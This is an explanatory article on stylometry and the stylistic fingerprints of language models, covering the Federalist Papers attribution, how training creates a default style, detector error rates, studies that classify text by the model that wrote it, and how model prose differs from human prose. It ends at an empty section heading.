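# Stylistic fingerprints of language models and the homogenization of human writing

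## Style, stylometry and how language models come to write

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. These models use some words, such as "delve" and "underscore", and some sentence structures far more often than people do. Researchers call such a pattern a fingerprint when it is stable enough to distinguish a model's text from human text or from the text of other models.

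Four questions follow. Do the fingerprints persist as developers change their models and users change their instructions? Do people pick up the models' habits when they write or speak without one? Can software reliably tell text a person wrote with a model's help from text a person wrote alone? What does a society lose if its writing grows more alike?

In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Chavda and colleagues (2026) ran a detector, software that judges whether a human or a model wrote a text, on a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Many of the pages are older than ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35%, according to the study's published methodology. Reported use of AI for writing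 is also rising. In YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, 51% of Americans say they never use AI to write, down from 60% in August 2025, and 17% say they use it at least weekly, up from 12%. Neither estimate is exact, because detectors make mistakes and people may misreport their use to pollsters.

### Telling authors apart by counting small words

The idea that writers leave measurable traces in their text is much older than LLMs. Stylometry measures writing style by counting features such as common words, word sequences and grammatical forms. Its classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton left a list of who wrote what shortly before his death in 1804, and Madison provided a different list that was published in 1818. Twelve papers remained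 in dispute between the two men.

Reading the essays closely was little help, because Hamilton and Madison wrote in the same ornate manner. Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, turned instead to function words, which are articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words, such as "the", "of" and "and", that hold a sentence together and have almost no meaning of their own. No authoritative list of them exists. Many researchers use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in a body of writing, according to *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026).

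Such words help identify authors because their rates barely depend on the topic. "War" is common in an essay about armies and rare in one about voting, whoever the author is. "Upon" isn't tied to any topic, and Hamilton used it about three times in every thousand words, while Madison used it about once in six thousand.

To get from rates to a verdict, Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence. They illustrate it with "also". Suppose Hamilton uses the word 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. If each man's uses scatter at random around his usual rate, the chance of exactly four is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison. The ratio between those chances, the likelihood ratio, is about 10 to 1 for Madison, and it enters the rule like this:

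final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who began undecided should now favor Madison by 10 to 1, while someone who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favor Hamilton by about 100 to 1. One word is therefore weak evidence, but if the words vary more or less independently, their ratios multiply, and thirty weak clues can combine into a strong one.

Using thirty words, Mosteller and Wallace found that the odds favoured Madison over Hamilton as the author of all twelve disputed Federalist papers. The odds were weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1 after they had reduced them to correct for known sources of exaggeration. They had not expected the dullest, most frequent words to distinguish the two authors best. In *From Small to Large Language Models*, Jeong and Rockova (2025) reanalysed the same essays and found that text representations from LLMs separated the authors less well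 than a small statistical model built on function words, which also pointed to Madison. Some scholars still think the disputed papers were joint work.

Two details of the 1963 study matter for later work. First, a method looks better than it is on the text used to tune it. In a simpler version of the analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose their words using half of the papers of known authorship and tested them on the other half. The gap between Hamilton's and Madison's scores was 6.9 standard deviations on the half used to choose the words and 4.5 on the other half. Second, editing can affect the result. A reporter for Time asked whether Hamilton might have written the disputed papers and Madison merely struck out every "upon". Mosteller and Wallace thought this unlikely, since it would have taken enormous revisions, but they found that one "upon", present in the newspaper text of No. 58 and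 missing from the book edition, moved the odds by a factor of about 16. The attribution of No. 58 held because the odds were millions to one, but a light edit could reverse the answer for a short text with few clues.

Later researchers simplified the arithmetic. The best-known measure, which Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes, is Burrows's Delta. For each of the *n* most frequent words it takes the rate in a text and expresses it as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the whole collection. The distance between texts A and B is the average difference across those words:

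Δ(A, B) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*z*(A) − *z*(B)|

The most likely author is the candidate whose known writing is most similar to the disputed text. According to Mikros, all such work assumes that each person uses language in a distinctive way and that the features of this use recur consistently enough to compare.

The formula does not require the author to be a person. A researcher can have a model produce a few thousand texts, count the words, and treat the model as one more candidate. Deciding which of several known models wrote a text is called attribution. It works only if the second assumption also holds for models, which can write in almost any style on request. The assumption does hold, because training gives a model a consistent style that it uses when nobody asks for a different one.

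### How training produces a default style

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to assign a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(text) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. This stage produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering the user. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida, followed by dates and fragments that read like leftover text from a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone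 through the later stages, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms in two sentences and stopped.

Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, still by predicting one token at a time. In preference training, which follows, human raters or models standing in for them compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Often a separate reward model first learns to predict the raters' choices and then scores new answers in bulk. In direct preference optimization, the developer skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. It works on whole responses and also shows the model what kind of answer to avoid. Many developers now add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics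 and code.

Each stage of training favours some ways of writing over others. Next-token prediction favours common phrasing over rare, as Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) point out in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. Preference training then seems to turn slight preferences into habits. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one a base model and the other fully trained, continue the same 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the trained one, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. They also showed raters pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of them richer in words like these. Raters preferred the richer one only slightly more than half the time (52.4%), but Juzek and Ward think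 that training on many such choices entrenches the preference. The two Llama versions differ in other respects too, so the evidence that preference training caused the increase is good but not conclusive.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides a rarer kind of evidence because the company could inspect its own reward. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The word also spread to answers outside that setting, and from there into training data for GPT-5.5, which launched without the setting.

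A reward model's choices can also differ from those of the people it stands in for. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and automated judges chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all the biases tested. Some features of a language model's style may therefore be ones that few readers wanted.

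### Generated, assisted and taken up

A reader who sees "delve" in an article cannot tell from the word alone how it got there. A model may have written the whole article from a one-line request, which makes it AI-generated text. The author may have had a model tighten a draft or suggest wording along the way, which makes it AI-assisted text. Or the author may have typed every word alone, having picked up "delve" from months of reading model prose. Researchers call this last case uptake, meaning that people adopt a model's habits in language they produce without a model.

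A word can become more frequent for several reasons. Suppose "underscore" appears in one scientific abstract in a hundred, and two years later in three. The rise could come from two fully generated abstracts in each hundred, if both contained the word, or from twenty human drafts revised by a model that added the word to one in ten. It could also come from two authors who picked up the word from their reading, or from ordinary fashion, which changed word frequencies long before 2022. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence from outside the text, such as a record of how the author wrote it, or unscripted speech.

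If people stopped using models tomorrow, generated and assisted text would disappear from new writing, but uptake, the habits people have picked up from models, would remain. Uptake also makes prose written without a model look more like a model's, which makes detectors less reliable.

AI assistance with writing takes many forms. In a YouGov survey from August 2025, half of the Americans who used AI to help them write used it to generate ideas, 48% to revise particular sentences or phrases, and 35% to write parts of a document. If someone takes an idea from a model but words it themselves, word counts may not detect the model's influence. The Pew estimate for webpages combines wholly generated and heavily edited pages.

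### The two error rates of a detector

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it calls AI-written, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. For example, suppose students wrote 80 essays alone and a model wrote 20. If a detector flags 4 of the students' essays and misses 5 of the model's, its false-positive rate is 5% (4 in 80) and its false-negative rate is 25% (5 in 20).

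A teacher most wants to know what share of flagged essays were flagged wrongly, which neither figure measures. The detector flagged 19 essays, 15 correctly and 4 wrongly, so about one flag in five was false even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. That share would be higher in a class where fewer students had used a model.

The two rates also trade off against each other. Pew's detector, for example, scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1. Raising the cut-off for a flag reduces false flags on human writing but lets more generated text through. Many detectors base their scores on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Assisted text doesn't fit either rate well. One tester may class a human draft with a model's edits as "human" and another as "AI", and their error rates then measure different things.

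### Homogenization belongs to the group

Homogenization means that texts by different people become more alike. It describes a group of texts, so each text can improve while the group becomes less varied. If thirty students each use a model to repair a weak story, each might get a better mark while their teacher reads the same opening over and over. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, as summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the assisted stories more similar.

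*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages, drawing sixteen answers to every prompt and measuring how much they differed in meaning. The two fully trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning. On story prompts, an automated judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, though the stories had become formulaic. The range of wording held steady or widened, so a count of distinct words would not have detected the loss of variety in meaning.

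How much variety a model loses, and at which stage, depends on its training data. One version lost 62% during instruction tuning, while the other lost 38% at that stage and a further 23% during preference training. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Fine-tuning can also bring a model's variety closer to that of human writing. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models started out more varied than the human texts they were meant to match, and further training reduced the gap.

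Sixteen answers from one model differ from sixteen people's essays, because people bring their own requests and drafts and discard some of what they get. A model's sameness homogenizes human writing only if many people rely on the same few models and keep much of the output. Sourati and colleagues argue that this is happening and that it reinforces itself, because users absorb the common phrasing and use it in their own expression. They extend the concern from style to epistemic diversity, the variety of beliefs, evidence, questions and ways of reasoning in a group. Word counts alone cannot establish this much larger claim.

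## Classification experiments: tracing a text to the model that wrote it

If training gives each model a default style, a program trained on enough of a model's answers should recognize new ones. To test this, researchers send the same prompts to several models, so that differences between the answers come from the models and not from the questions. They label each answer with its source and use the labeled answers to train a classifier, a program that sorts new items into the same categories. Then they run the classifier on answers to prompts that were not in its training data, for the same reason that Mosteller and Wallace held back half of their papers, and compare its accuracy with chance. With five models and equal numbers of answers, blind guessing is right 20% of the time, and no classifier could do better if all five models wrote alike.

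Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell apart answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 answers from each model for training and another 1,000 for testing. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time. When it had to choose between only two models, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%, depending on the pair. Sun and the other researchers were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

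The classifier mostly relies on which words a model uses, down to how often it writes "the". Accuracy was still 88.9% when Sun and colleagues scrambled the word order of every answer, but fell to 39.1% when they scrambled the letters. To check that the classifier did not find differences where there were hardly any, they also had it distinguish between answers from the same model under two different sampling settings, the rules for picking among likely next tokens. It was right at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

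### Where in training the fingerprint arises

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with four families of open models, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy was 96.3% for the instruction-tuned versions and 87.3% for the base versions. So pretraining alone makes a family's text recognizable, and the later training stages seem to make it more so.

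The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because the tuned models answered chat requests while the base models continued passages from web pages. Formatting accounts for part of it. With every word replaced by a placeholder, leaving only headings, lists, bold type and similar marks, the classifier still identified the tuned models 77.7% of the time, but the base models only 38.5%. With punctuation and other special characters removed instead, the gap grew to 18 points (93.8% against 75.4%), so the tuned models probably differ more from one another in wording too.

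Sun and colleagues got clearer evidence by swapping training data. When they tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of dialogues written by ChatGPT, accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also tuned two copies of a single Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier told the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. The answers a model learns to imitate can therefore matter more than the base model it started from. These experiments covered only instruction tuning, so they don't show how much preference training adds.

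### What remains after paraphrase

Removing the obvious clues one at a time and measuring accuracy after each step shows how much a fingerprint depends on them. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026), a study led from the University of Tehran, did this with one model from each of eight families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each model answered 799 open-ended prompts. The researchers trained on about 80% of the prompts and tested on the rest, in five rounds, so that each prompt was in the test set once.

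They described each answer in four ways: by its layout and length (headings, lists, commas, number of sentences), by stylometric measures such as function-word rates and sequences of grammatical forms, by the frequencies of its words and letter sequences, and by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Then they cut words from both ends of the answers, usually fifteen at each, which removes stock openings and closings. They stripped the formatting, then the capitals, punctuation and emojis. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers, changing the wording and sentence structure but keeping every claim and roughly the same length.

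| Text given to the classifier | Layout and length only (%) | Words and letter sequences only (%) | All four combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 52.4 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Both ends cut | 48.8 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Ends cut, formatting removed | 41.9 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| Ends cut, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 25.6 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| A third of the sentences paraphrased | 50.9 | 74.4 | 77.9 |
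| Whole answer paraphrased | 48.1 | 68.2 | 71.9 |
| Whole answer paraphrased, then all the removals | 23.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 |

Layout is the most fragile clue. It identifies the right model half the time in the original answers and less than a quarter of the time after the harshest treatment. Word choice holds up much better. Even after another model had rewritten every sentence and the researchers had removed all surface marks, the combined classifier was right 55.9% of the time. That is more than four times the rate of guessing, but far too low to settle which model wrote a particular text.

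Sun and colleagues found a smaller loss. Accuracy among their five chat services was 91.4% after paraphrase and 91.8% after translation into Chinese, but fell to 58.1% when another model summarized each answer in one paragraph. They trained fresh classifiers on the altered texts, so these figures apply to an investigator who knows what kind of rewriting took place. They also had about 10,000 training answers per model, compared with about 640 for Modarres and colleagues, and accuracy in Sun and colleagues' tests rose with the number of examples. The larger training set and shorter list of candidates probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Since a paraphrase replaces most of the wording, some of the remaining signal must come from the content of each model's answers.

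### New prompts, topics and languages

Fingerprints carry over well to new prompts. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on the four tuned open models' answers to one collection of prompts and tested them on three others, some consisting of real users' conversations. Accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%. Instructions about form also made little difference. Accuracy was 93.0% with prompts limiting answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% with prompts requiring plain text without formatting.

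Much simpler methods also work. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, counted short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech and fed the counts to an ordinary classifier. On a collection of texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude, it had an F1 score of 0.936 for ChatGPT and 0.920 for Claude. F1 falls when a classifier misses an author's texts or credits that author with someone else's. For the largest model in each of seven families, they also had the classifier separate human from machine text in subject areas absent from its training data, and found no significant drop in performance. But it missed many more machine-written texts when they came from a model absent from the training data.

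Giving the models a narrow role does not remove the differences between their styles. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), all the models wrote political analysis, and a classifier identified them with F1 scores of 1.000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.996 for GPT-5.2 and 0.945 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose style varied most.

However, a model is generally much easier to recognize when it writes freely than when it reworks text it is given. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained five types of task. Accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice, 87.8% for stories and 84.7% for explanations. It fell to 35.9% when the models had to rewrite a passage and to 39.4% when they had to combine four source notes into one text. In both of those tasks, the supplied material determines much of the content and wording, so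 the model makes fewer choices that could identify it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, since the classifier recognized 75% of its rewrites and all of its texts combined from notes.

Models also have fingerprints in other languages, but these transfer poorly between languages. Modarres and colleagues translated the prompts into Persian and Mandarin Chinese and trained a separate classifier for each language. These classifiers identified the right family 86.4% and 83.6% of the time, slightly more often than in English. A classifier trained in one of the three languages and tested in another was right only 33.4% of the time on average. Some habits, such as how a model lays out an answer, carry over, but a classifier has to learn word choice again for each language.

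### Later versions of the same model

Developers replace their models every few months, and a habit can appear between one version and the next, as "goblin" did in ChatGPT. An attribution tool is therefore usually older than some of the models it has to recognize. To measure how much this matters, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained on one version from each of five families, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested on three later versions of each, up to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The texts were about 90 to 220 words long, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

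Their method, ATLAS, works differently from an ordinary classifier, which learns a boundary between the families. Ko and colleagues adapt a small open language model to each family's texts, which gives them five specialized models. Each specialized model then assigns a probability to every token of a disputed text. For one token, in simplified form, the score of family *k* is

*r*ₖ = the product, over every other family *j*, of min(*p*ₖ / *p*ⱼ, 1)

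where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model adapted to family *k* gives the token. The score is 1 if no other family's model makes the token more likely, and it shrinks towards 0 as the others explain it better. The program averages the scores over the whole text and picks the family with the highest average.

These scores are likelihood ratios like those of Mosteller and Wallace, but capped so that each lies between 0 and 1. One strange token can therefore change the average only a little, whereas a single "upon" could shift Mosteller and Wallace's odds considerably. The cap alone raised accuracy on later versions by about 4.5 points.

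ATLAS was right 99.7% of the time on text from the model versions it was trained on. Its accuracy fell only to 98.0% on patents and forum questions, after training on news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and reviews. It fell to 84.3% on later model versions, and to 74.3% when both the version and the kind of text were new. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' approach, retrained on the same data, fell from 99.6% to 72.0% on later versions and 65.3% when both changed. Accuracy kept falling as versions got further from the one used in training.

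A family's fingerprint persists across versions but fades, and the errors skew toward Claude. ATLAS attributed 32.5% of the texts by later Gemini versions to Claude, and 13.7% of those by later GPT versions. When the kind of text changed as well, it attributed more than half of the Gemini texts to Claude. It still recognized more than 92% of Claude's own texts, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it also attributed many other models' texts to Claude.

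### Close relatives and distilled models

Attribution gets harder as the candidate models become more alike. Modarres and colleagues compared four Llama models in pairs, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was lowest, at 61.4%, between the smaller (8-billion-parameter) and larger (70-billion-parameter) versions of Llama 3.1, and highest, at 72.1%, between the larger version and Llama 4 Maverick. Models of different generations were often easier to tell apart than models of different sizes from the same generation. After the texts were fully paraphrased and surface cues were removed, accuracy fell below 60% for every pair.

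Llama models may be unusually hard to tell apart. The same test gave 82.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4 and 94.4% for two releases of Mistral Small, but only 66.7% for two releases of DeepSeek V4. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a classifier choosing among four sizes of Qwen 2.5 was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Modarres and colleagues tested how small a difference a classifier can detect. They trained a small add-on that adapted a Llama model and a Qwen model to mathematics problems, then applied it at strengths from 5% to 100%. A classifier using words and letter sequences told the adapted versions from the original 60.2% of the time on average for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen. It could barely tell one strength from the next (51.5% and 56.5%).

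Modarres and colleagues could also distinguish distilled models from their teachers, which is more surprising because a distilled model, the student, is trained to imitate another model, the teacher. Their classifier separated student from teacher 74.6% of the time for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, so these students were at least as easy to tell from their teachers as most of the Llama models were from one another.

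Yet a student can carry its teacher's fingerprint. Ko and colleagues took six public models whose makers had stated which family the teacher came from (GPT, Claude or Gemini) and used ATLAS to classify each student's texts by the family they resembled most. For all six models, ATLAS assigned the largest share of texts, between 63.3% and 93.6%, to the true teacher's family. This held for two students of GPT built on different base models, which fits the data swap by Sun and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because a student can differ from its teacher and still be closer to it than to any other family.

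### Candidates missing from the list

All these experiments give the classifier a fixed list of candidates, one of which is the true author. In practice, the author may be a person or a model that isn't on the list, and the classifier will then choose the closest candidate. Sun and colleagues showed this by leaving one model out of training at a time and testing the classifier on that model's answers. With Grok-2 left out, it assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

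In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Bitton, Bitton and Nisan of Copyleaks, which sells detection software, reduced wrong attributions by combining three different classifiers. They trained each on texts from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models and accepted an answer only when all three agreed. If each classifier errs with probability *p* and the errors are independent, all three err together with probability *p*³, so an error rate of 1% would become one in a million. In practice the errors overlap, and the gain was smaller. The share of texts wrongly assigned to a given family fell from 0.18% under majority voting to 0.04% under unanimity. The three classifiers disagreed on 1.06% of 200,000 test texts and were right on 99.88% of the rest.

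The abstentions are useful when a text comes from a model that was not in the training data. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of texts by Microsoft's phi-4 and on all texts by Grok-1. But Tech.co's *Study: DeepSeek Could Be Training on OpenAI's Output* reports that they agreed on OpenAI for 74.2% of texts by DeepSeek-R1, which was also absent from training. The evidence doesn't fully support the headline's inference, because similar training data or similar preference training could also make a model resemble OpenAI's. ATLAS assigned 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. Ko and colleagues describe these as resemblances, since nobody has publicly established whether either model was trained on another model's output.

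### Short, mixed and altered texts

Short texts are also harder to trace. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics* that chance variation hides the differences between models in a short text. When Modarres and colleagues gave their classifier only 50 words of a paraphrased and stripped answer, it was right 22% to 27% of the time, and it did best with the last 50 words. With the full answer, it was right about 50% of the time. Sun and colleagues' classifiers improved little beyond about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. McGovern and colleagues used texts of 300 to 500 words and warn that shorter ones may not contain enough signal. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes a similar limit for subject matter. Model families favor different topics across many answers, but the preference is often too weak to identify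 the source of a single answer.

Tian found in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) that when a model takes over a conversation begun by another, it drifts towards the first model's style. People can also partly disguise a model's fingerprint.

Texts written jointly by a person and a model are the hardest to trace in these studies. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on news articles by seven open models, and it identified which model had written a new article 99.8% of the time. It did nearly as well (98.8%) when each model had rewritten its own earlier text. When the models had revised or continued text written by people, it was right only 41.9% of the time. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time, and the best of the nine competing methods reached 32.4%.

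## Comparisons of model and human prose: what the fingerprints consist of and where they come from

A classifier can recognize a model's text without showing which features distinguish it from human writing. To find those features, researchers compare model text with human text that has the same subject, genre and audience. A common way to produce matching texts is to give a model the first part of something a person wrote, ask it to continue, and compare the result with what the person wrote next.

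### Grammar

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, did this with 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs and television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Llama 3, two of them base models and two fully trained. They then counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, and found gaps like these for GPT-4o:

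| Construction | Example | GPT-4o's rate as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left, slamming the door" | 5.3 |
| Clause with "that" as subject | "That he won surprised her" | 2.6 |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development" | 2.1 |
| Two phrases joined by "and" | "speed and accuracy" | 1.9 |
| Passive with no agent | "The road was closed" | about 0.5 |

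The result is prose packed with nouns and information, which GPT-4o wrote even when continuing a television script. The fully trained Llama models leaned the same way, while the base models stayed close to human rates. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had much the same habits as the 8-billion-parameter one. Some habits were particular to one developer's models. Both versions of GPT-4o joined whole clauses with words like "and" less often than people do, while all four Llama models did so more often.

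People's style also varies from page to page, so a gap between model and human means little until one knows how far a single author's text drifts by itself. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, build this into their measure:

stylistic shift = average gap between model and human passages ÷ standard error of the gap between two consecutive human passages

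Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *LLM style*, summarizes findings that models tended to shift towards dense, informational prose, by amounts that varied a lot between models, and that they matched Czech style much less well than English.

The gap is modest in scientific writing, probably because scientists already write densely. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a statistical model using linguistic features reached an AUC of 0.65, which means that, given a random human text and a random LLM text, it would correctly tell which was which 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The LLM texts had more negations and adverbial clauses and fewer conjunctions and dates, partly because LLMs often delete references when asked to improve a draft. Essays that people write with a model contain about half as many pronouns, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written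 Language* (2026).

Newer models differ from people in other ways. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examines conversations, coding sessions and school essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, and counts constructions known to slow readers down. All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people do. They also more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In conversation, most of them stacked nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator") and omitted the optional "that" from relative clauses more often than people do.

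To check whether the subject matter forced these choices, Clark and his coauthors machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the constructions became rarer, as did nouns turned into verbs, such as "calendar it". But machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording whoever wrote the original, so the comparison with human text is better evidence. That comparison is also imperfect, because the human baseline for conversation was film and television subtitles, and scriptwriters polish their dialogue.

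### Marker words and how to score them

Reinhart and colleagues also found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts. Both words would be unremarkable in a novel, but GPT-4o also used them in genres where they are out of place.

Ratios of this kind can mislead. One base Llama model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, avoids the problem by counting how many texts contain a word, however often it occurs in each. He drew up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, cut each one near the middle, and had GPT-4.1 mini continue the first half. From every model continuation, and from every original second half, he took a window of 12 words.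 If *c* of *N* windows contain a word, its prevalence is

prevalence = (*c* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

and its score is

score = ln(prevalence in model continuations / prevalence in human continuations)

A score of 0 means that the model and the human writers used the word equally often. The added half keeps the score finite when no human continuation contains the word. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the 100,000 model continuations and in 16 of the human ones. The denominators cancel, so its score is ln(5180.5 / 16.5), or about 5.75. This means a model continuation was about 314 times as likely to contain the word.

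"Additionally" tops the English list with a score of 6.74, having appeared in 421 model continuations and no human ones. It is followed by "emphasize", "revolutionize", "revitalize" and "captivated". Scores for such words depend heavily on very small human counts. If two of the human continuations had contained "additionally", its score would have dropped to 5.13. A high score also doesn't mean that a word is common. "Revitalize" scores 4.49 but appeared in only 44 model continuations, whereas "emphasize" appeared in one in 19.

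Juzek built a separate list for each of the 34 languages, and many of the same ideas turned up. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among the 200 highest-scoring content words in 24 languages, including German, Turkish and Chinese. Nouns such as "importance" appeared in 20 of the lists and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. He picked these three concepts after reading the lists, so we can't tell from the counts how much overlap to expect by chance. To test this separately, he used embeddings to find the closest match in each non-English list for each of the 20 top English words. The average similarity was 0.730, compared with 0.668 for randomly chosen English words of the same parts of speech (p = 0.006). But embeddings are a crude measure here. For example, they placed "emphasize" closer to the Dutch verb for "finish" than to *beklemtonen*, which means "emphasize".

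These lists describe GPT's habits more than those of LLMs in general. When Juzek reran the English test with new random seeds, the rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.92 for a list from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, 0.85 for Claude Haiku, and only 0.46 for Gemini.

### Rhetoric, punctuation and stories

Model families also differ in their turns of phrase. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, compared articles by nine models with human articles on the same topics. It found nearly 13,000 words, phrases and constructions that are more common in model text, about 65% of them distinctive of a single model family, according to 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), the agency's own account, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses negative descriptions, which state what something is not,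 12 times as often as human writers. Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often, and Gemini uses intensifiers, words that strengthen other words, 13 times as often.

Models also repeat themselves more than human writers do. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the model texts and 870 times in the large human collection, and the human writers used a wider range of words and phrases. Models also vary their sentence lengths less. The six older models in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* wrote proportionally more sentences of 10 to 30 tokens than journalists did, and fewer long ones. Model prose may be becoming less varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* finds less variety in grammar, and especially in vocabulary, in the newer, instruction-tuned generation of models than in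 the older one. The *New York Times* articles used for comparison changed little over the same period.

In fiction, the habits extend to plot. Reinhart's bibliography describes a 2026 study by Russell and colleagues, who extracted features of plot, theme and perspective from 5,000-word stories. The models' stories over-explained their themes and kept to a single tidy plot line, while people's stories were more morally ambiguous and handled time in more complicated ways. GPT overused dream sequences, and events in Claude's stories escalated very little.

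### Are the habits in the training data?

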